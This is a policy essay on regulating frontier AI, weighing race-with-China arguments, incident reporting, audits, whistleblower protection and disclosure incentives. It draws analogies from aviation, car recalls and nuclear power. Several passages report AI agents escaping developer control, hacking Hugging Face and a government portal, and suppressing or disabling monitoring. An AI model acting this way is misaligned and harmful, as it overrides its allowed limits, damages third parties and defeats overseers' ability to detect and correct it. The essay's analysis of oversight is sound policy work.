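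Europe's experience suggests that companies facing strict rules withhold products before they think of leaving. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions. Apple released its AI features on iPhones in the EU about five months later than in the United States, and blamed EU competition law. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next models for images and text in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable.

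Europeans were worse off because they had to wait for these products or do without them. But the companies were not known to have moved or slowed any research because of the rules. We can also infer little from these cases about what developers would do if the strict country were the United States, where they have most of their staff and data centres.

### Whether losing the lead is the worse outcome

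Anthropic argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for these systems. Someone who accepts this still has to compare two risks. Suppose a rule lowers the probability of a catastrophe by a, and raises the probability of losing the lead by b. If the catastrophe would do harm C, and losing the lead would do harm H, the rule is worth having when

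a × C > b × H.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, C is at least as large as H, and the rule is justified whenever it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of losing the lead. That reduction, a, should count the danger from all developers, because the rule will achieve much less than its supporters hoped if a careless foreign developer takes the lead and causes the same catastrophe.

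The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that giving up safety rules to win the AI race is self-defeating. Doing so makes sense only if speed brings a lasting lead, rules hold innovation back, and racing makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting safety for a brief advantage. Good rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. When every country drops its safeguards, all become more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems nobody can control.

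The point about innovation is the weakest, because Europe's privacy law certainly held some firms back. The point about lasting leads conflicts with ChinaTalk's analysis, although Abiri and ChinaTalk both conclude that the competitive risk of regulation is acceptable. Abiri thinks leads disappear quickly, so there is little to protect, whereas ChinaTalk thinks the American lead is sturdy enough to survive a slowdown.

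Someone who favours racing could accept that leads are short but argue that one short lead might be decisive if the leader used it to build AI that improved itself faster than anyone could follow. The disagreement probably depends mainly on whether that will happen, which estimates of the current gap can't settle. If it does, a few months will matter enormously, but mistakes will also be hardest to correct then. Otherwise, whether a lead is seven months or three matters mostly for business and for ordinary military and cyber advantages.

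Chinese leaders may not see the contest as a race to build the best models. Astral Codex Ten describes their strategy as staying close behind in models while using AI in factories, robots and weapons. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) likewise says the idea of a race oversimplifies the two countries' aims.

People who want a bigger lead before accepting limits usually don't say how big it has to be. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace. Supporters of the race objection could address this by stating in advance what lead would make a limit acceptable, such as nine months on secret tests.

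### An agreement with China

If both countries slowed by the same proportion, s − f would be zero and the lead would not shrink. An agreement to do so would therefore remove the objection more completely than any estimate of China's lag. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the United States could start slowing without an agreement, but a deeper or longer slowdown would be much safer with one.

Beijing has its own reasons to worry about powerful models. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Reuters report from the summer of 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits would control who uses the models, but developers in China could still improve them at full speed. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* leaves open whether Xi Jinping would license, lock down or freely allow a Chinese model as good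 at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

On 25 September, after Xi's state visit, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with another exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. Amodei welcomed the channel, which could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. That would make fast development a little less dangerous without slowing it. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced an agreed limit on development or any other substantial result.

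Like a pacing pact between companies, a limit would need verification. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre, fund research on verification, and develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their help. These measures still have to be researched and built, so a treaty that relied on them would be some way off.

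Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety and keep the chip controls. The controls might help, because America could offer access to chips in exchange for inspections. But they also give Beijing a strong reason to build its own supply, as Brookings notes, and to distrust an American proposal to slow down. If Chinese chipmakers do as well as UBS expects, the offer will be worth much less by 2028.

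## The case for oversight that reaches only part of the way

A verified agreement with China is some way off, and Congress is unlikely to limit the pace of development while Trump resists the idea. Many supporters of regulation therefore ask for less, such as incident reports, outside audits and protection for employees who speak up. A developer could obey all of these rules and still build more capable models as fast as it does now. The argument for having them anyway rests on three premises:

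1. Some rules reduce harm without slowing anyone down.
2. Partial rules produce information and institutions that stronger rules will need.
3. Partial rules don't make matters worse.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, written for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Branch (2026) asks Congress for testing before deployment, standard incident reports, independent assessments and a clear government power to intervene. Branch concedes that none of these would eliminate AI risk.

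### Lower risk at the same pace

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of a serious incident every year, and that an incident at one is independent of incidents at the others. The chance of at least one incident in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A new rule then requires safer test environments. Three developers comply, which halves their risk, and two ignore it. The chance of at least one incident falls to

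1 − 0.95³ × 0.9² = 31%.

The pace of capability gains might not change at all. The fastest developer sets that pace, and a better-isolated test environment wouldn't necessarily delay that developer's next model.

It matters a lot which developers comply. The table compares five equally risky developers with a group in which A, B and C are careful and D and E are not. The average risk is 10% in both rows.

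| Yearly risk of an incident | No rule | A, B and C comply | D and E comply | All five comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for each developer | 41% | 31% | 34% | 23% |
| 5% for A, B and C; 17.5% for D and E | 42% | 37% | 29% | 23% |

The chance of an incident falls by about five percentage points if only the careful developers comply, and by 13 if only the careless ones do. Voluntary schemes probably attract careful companies first, so they may achieve less than you'd expect from their membership. A statute with a threshold covers every company above it, although officials still have to make the careless ones obey.

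The calculation also assumes that incidents at different developers are independent. If all five ran their tests on software with the same flaw, and that flaw caused every incident, fixing it at three of them would not change the chance of at least one incident. The flaw that OpenAI's agents found in the Brotli compression tool shows that a shared flaw is realistic. A public report of such a flaw would do more good than a rule that only some companies follow, because everyone could then install the fix.

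Nobody has measured how much any safeguard lowers the risk. OpenAI's experience suggests that better monitoring at least shortens incidents. According to the California Department of Justice complaint, OpenAI said that in July it didn't learn it had lost control of its agents until days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In September, OpenAI's systems detected an escape within minutes, though the run continued for two more hours.

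The gain looks smaller over several years. An annual risk of 41% means a 93% chance of at least one incident in five years, and an annual risk of 31% means an 84% chance. Reducing the number of incidents is still worthwhile if people can recover from the harm. Someone who thinks a single incident could kill everyone will care mainly about whether the partial rule leads to stronger oversight before one happens.

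### The incidents OpenAI did not publish

By the time California sued OpenAI in November, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, according to the complaint. It had told state investigators of more than 80, IBTimes UK reports. The public therefore knew of about a third at most. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says the higher number is also more than outside researchers had found.

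The gap does not show that OpenAI hid 53 attacks. Losing control of an agent is not the same as a successful break-in, the claims are untested in court, and OpenAI may have left out minor events or covered several in one report. OpenAI denies stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state, however, points to an agent that hacked an Australian government portal for health statistics in June.

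OpenAI had started to publish more on its own. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. These steps are useful, but the company decides what belongs in a public report, and readers can't tell how much it left out unless they know the total.

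The total came from an official investigation, which supports the premise that government oversight produces information. It is weaker support for the state AI statutes, because California's attorney general was using his general powers and the state's emergency office had decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. An AI statute could have produced the figure earlier, but SB 53 did not.

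A count is also hard to interpret without the number of tests. Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 test logs, or one in 47,000. At that rate, it would take about 3.8 million tests to find 80 incidents. OpenAI has not published how many tests it ran, and the two companies may not have counted the same things. If a law required only a count, the company that looked hardest for incidents might appear the most dangerous. Legislators could avoid this by making developers report how many tests they ran, what they counted as a loss of control and how they searched for it.

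Even OpenAI's own total may be too low, because developers can't report what they don't detect. According to the Associated Press, the company reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in California's lawsuit, in which each side must hand over evidence before trial, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

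### Whistleblowers, incident reports and audits

Employees can reveal problems that their company noticed but did not report, or chose not to investigate, but they take a personal risk in doing so. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. NPR reports that California now accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

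SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against some employees who take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report each month on their response, and brief their directors every quarter. But the act protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. An engineer outside the safety team who saw an agent break into another company's server would have to rely on other laws. California's general whistleblower law would help only if the engineer reasonably believed that someone had broken a law, which is hard to judge when no human intended the break-in.

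Incident reports cover more events and depend less on individual courage, but they include only events that the company detects and that meet the statute's definition. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois should let officials warn other developers sooner than California's 15-day deadline would.

Auditors can check whether a company's monitoring works and whether its reports are complete. Illinois's audits start in 2028, and two California bills show how a state might build a profession to do such work. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors, a channel for complaints about them and rules against conflicts of interest. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, private organisations approved by the attorney general would certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some injury claims.

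These systems have produced little so far. California's first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has no audits to examine. So there is still little evidence that partial rules provide information for later ones. There is better evidence that they give legislators a starting point. New York and Illinois reused California's thresholds and most of its definitions but shortened the reporting deadline. Illinois also added the audits that California had dropped.

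The same people and records could also help enforce a limit on pace. An inspector checking whether a developer had observed a waiting period would need to know how to read the developer's logs. Auditors who had spent two years inspecting developers in Illinois could do that sooner than a new agency.

### False reassurance and uneven costs

A weak audit can persuade people that someone competent has checked a company when nobody has. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. When the *Financial Times* reported irregularities in 2019, the approved accounts made it easier for German officials to distrust the journalists. The country's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from making new bets against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists at the newspaper. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting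 that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist.

AI evaluators could make similar mistakes, because the subject is new and few people understand it. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) warns that review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing".

But companies would still offer assurances without audits. OpenAI made the ones that California calls misleading when no law required an outside audit. An imperfect audit should therefore be compared with a company's unchecked assurances. Auditors can also disclose the limits of their work, as METR and Redwood did after investigating the Hugging Face attack, so readers could see how little the investigation proved about OpenAI's safety in general. Legislators could require every auditor to publish a list of what it asked for and did not get.

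Another criticism is that partial rules put the companies that obey them at a disadvantage. A compliant developer spends money and staff time on safeguards, while a rival that ignores the rules can spend them on improving its product. In the example with five equally risky developers, suppose the two that ignored the rule gained customers and became more careless as they grew. Each one's risk would have to rise from 10% to 17%, a large but conceivable increase, before the overall chance of an incident returned to 41%.

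Some safeguards cost far more than others. A report costs a frontier developer very little, whereas monitoring like OpenAI's takes a lot of computing power. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argues that without enforceable, uniform standards there will be a "race to the bottom", in which some companies cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences. On this view, uneven costs are a reason to apply a rule to every frontier developer and enforce it, and they count against having a rule at all only if officials can't do that.

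### Whether punishment discourages disclosure

Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, worries that companies will hide problems if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. He thinks policy should mainly aim to "maximize rapid disclosure, information sharing and collaborative remediation". Buie-Moltz reports his view in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

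Simple arithmetic supports the worry. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company R in lost customers and lawsuits. If it stays silent, officials find out with probability p, and the company then pays R plus a penalty K for concealment. A company that cares only about money will disclose when R is no more than p × (R + K), which means that

K ≥ R × (1 − p)/p.

If R is $50 million and p is 20%, the penalty for concealment must be at least $200 million. SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation is far below that. Fining the incident itself would make the problem worse, because at the same p, each dollar of that fine would raise the required concealment penalty by four dollars.

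Under the formula, a legislature can get more disclosure by making honest reporting less damaging to those who do it, raising the penalty for silence, or making silence riskier by protecting whistleblowers and sending in auditors. American aviation mostly uses the first approach. In December 1974, a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. A United crew had made nearly the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

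The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year and promised limited immunity. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. The scheme has since collected well over a million reports.

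AI regulators could copy much of this, for instance by having a neutral body receive reports of near misses and waiving fines for prompt, honest ones. But pilots report mainly their own mistakes, whereas a developer's report would pass through managers and lawyers with a trillion-dollar company to protect. Voluntary reports are also better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. And aviation combines immunity with compulsory licensing and accident investigation, so it isn't an example of disclosure without punishment.

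Car recalls show what tougher enforcement can do. American law requires a carmaker to notify the safety regulator within five working days of determining that a car has a safety defect. Some General Motors staff knew about faulty ignition switches, which could turn off the engine and disable the airbags, for about a decade before the company began recalling the cars in February 2014. The company's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The regulator fined GM $35 million in May 2014, the legal maximum at the time. By the end of the year, GM had recalled about 30 million vehicles worldwide for various defects, and all carmakers combined had recalled more than 60 million in the United States, about twice the previous record.

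The fine was tiny for GM, and carmakers were probably more afraid of lawsuits, a criminal investigation and hearings in Congress. Still, they disclosed far more defects once not reporting them became risky. The case also shows that a regulator has to act on the information it has. This one had considered investigating the airbag failures in 2007 and 2010 and decided against it both times.

Chris Parker, Laseter's colleague, also sees a parallel with recalls. He says companies need incentives to disclose defects that outsiders can't see, and credible consequences if they fail to act. Buie-Moltz adds that the parallel is imperfect, because a mechanic can replace a faulty part but an AI system may behave differently whenever its instructions or surroundings change.

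OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly supports each side. It released its six reports on 16 September, after 15 states had demanded transparency and California had begun a formal investigation, so legal pressure did not stop it from publishing. But California says the company answered subpoenas with redacted documents, as a company might if it expected officials to use its words against it.

One solution is to make separate bodies responsible for learning and punishment. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, American nuclear companies created an institute whose experts inspect one another's plants. The Los Angeles Times article, by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits it with making the industry both safer and more profitable. But the institute worked alongside a government regulator that could shut plants down. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom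 plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the problems fixed. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. AI developers could set up a similar institute, but no American regulator has a comparable power over their tests.

### A new agency, existing law, or holding out for more

Tom Wheeler of Brookings, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wants binding oversight that can change with the technology. *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024) summarises his case for a more agile approach, probably through a new agency, because existing ones lack the necessary culture, structure and staff. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Wheeler objects to the White House Accord because it lets companies set the scope and scale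 of their own oversight.

An agile agency could have changed the definition of a reportable incident in weeks, while California's legislature has to pass an amendment. The agency could also weaken a rule in weeks if a new administration wanted it to. The Cato Institute would worry about giving an agency that much discretion. It complains that even under the present agreements, nobody knows which agency judges whether a company has kept its commitments.

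Some people think it is more urgent for officials to use the powers they already have than to create a new agency. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Slippery slop* that AI executives talk as if no laws applied to them, although product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already do, and executives can be personally liable. She also notes that several judges have let such cases against AI companies proceed. But she doesn't think existing law is enough, and wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

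Courts have sometimes stopped an industry before legislators did. The Los Angeles Times article *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) describes hydraulic mining, in which gold miners blasted away Californian hillsides with jets of water. A court in effect outlawed the practice in 1884 under nuisance law, which California is now using against OpenAI. By then miners had been washing debris into the Sacramento Valley for some thirty years. General law has the advantage of covering every developer, with no minimum threshold. But it mostly applies after harm has occurred, so it suits damage that money can repair.

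Others fear that weak rules will replace strong ones. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, suspects that Amodei's September proposals for embedded evaluators and common standards could be an effort to pre-empt government regulation just as pressure for it was growing. Khan compares them to Meta's self-governance projects from about 2018, which seemed to her intended more to forestall scrutiny than to change the company's behaviour. City Journal, by contrast, calls self-regulation the best prospect for sensible measures.

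How much this fear should count depends on how long the weak rule delays the strong one. In the example with five equally risky developers, the expected number of incidents is 0.5 a year without a rule, 0.35 if three comply and 0.25 if all five do. Suppose a strong rule that covers all five would arrive in n years, and passing a weak rule now would postpone it by d years. The weak rule prevents 0.15 incidents a year for n years, then costs 0.10 a year for d years, so it is worth having if

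0.15n > 0.10d, or d < 1.5n.

If the strong rule were two years away, the weak one would be worthwhile unless it delayed the strong one by more than three years. This calculation assumes that all incidents are equally bad. If later incidents would be much worse because models would be more capable, even a shorter delay could outweigh the early benefit.

Cigarettes are the classic case of a long delay in regulation. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission decided to require health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. Congress instead passed a law in 1965 that required a mild warning on packs and barred the commission and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements for several years. The delay came from that ban rather than from the pack warning itself.

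Partial AI rules differ in the same way. California's SB 53 left New York and Illinois free to go further, and both did. The original FRONTIER Act would pre-empt some state rules, and SB 813's 2025 text would weaken some injury claims against certified developers. Either provision could make a modest rule an obstacle to a stronger one. Legislators who want the information now and a stronger law later can leave such clauses out or give them an expiry date.
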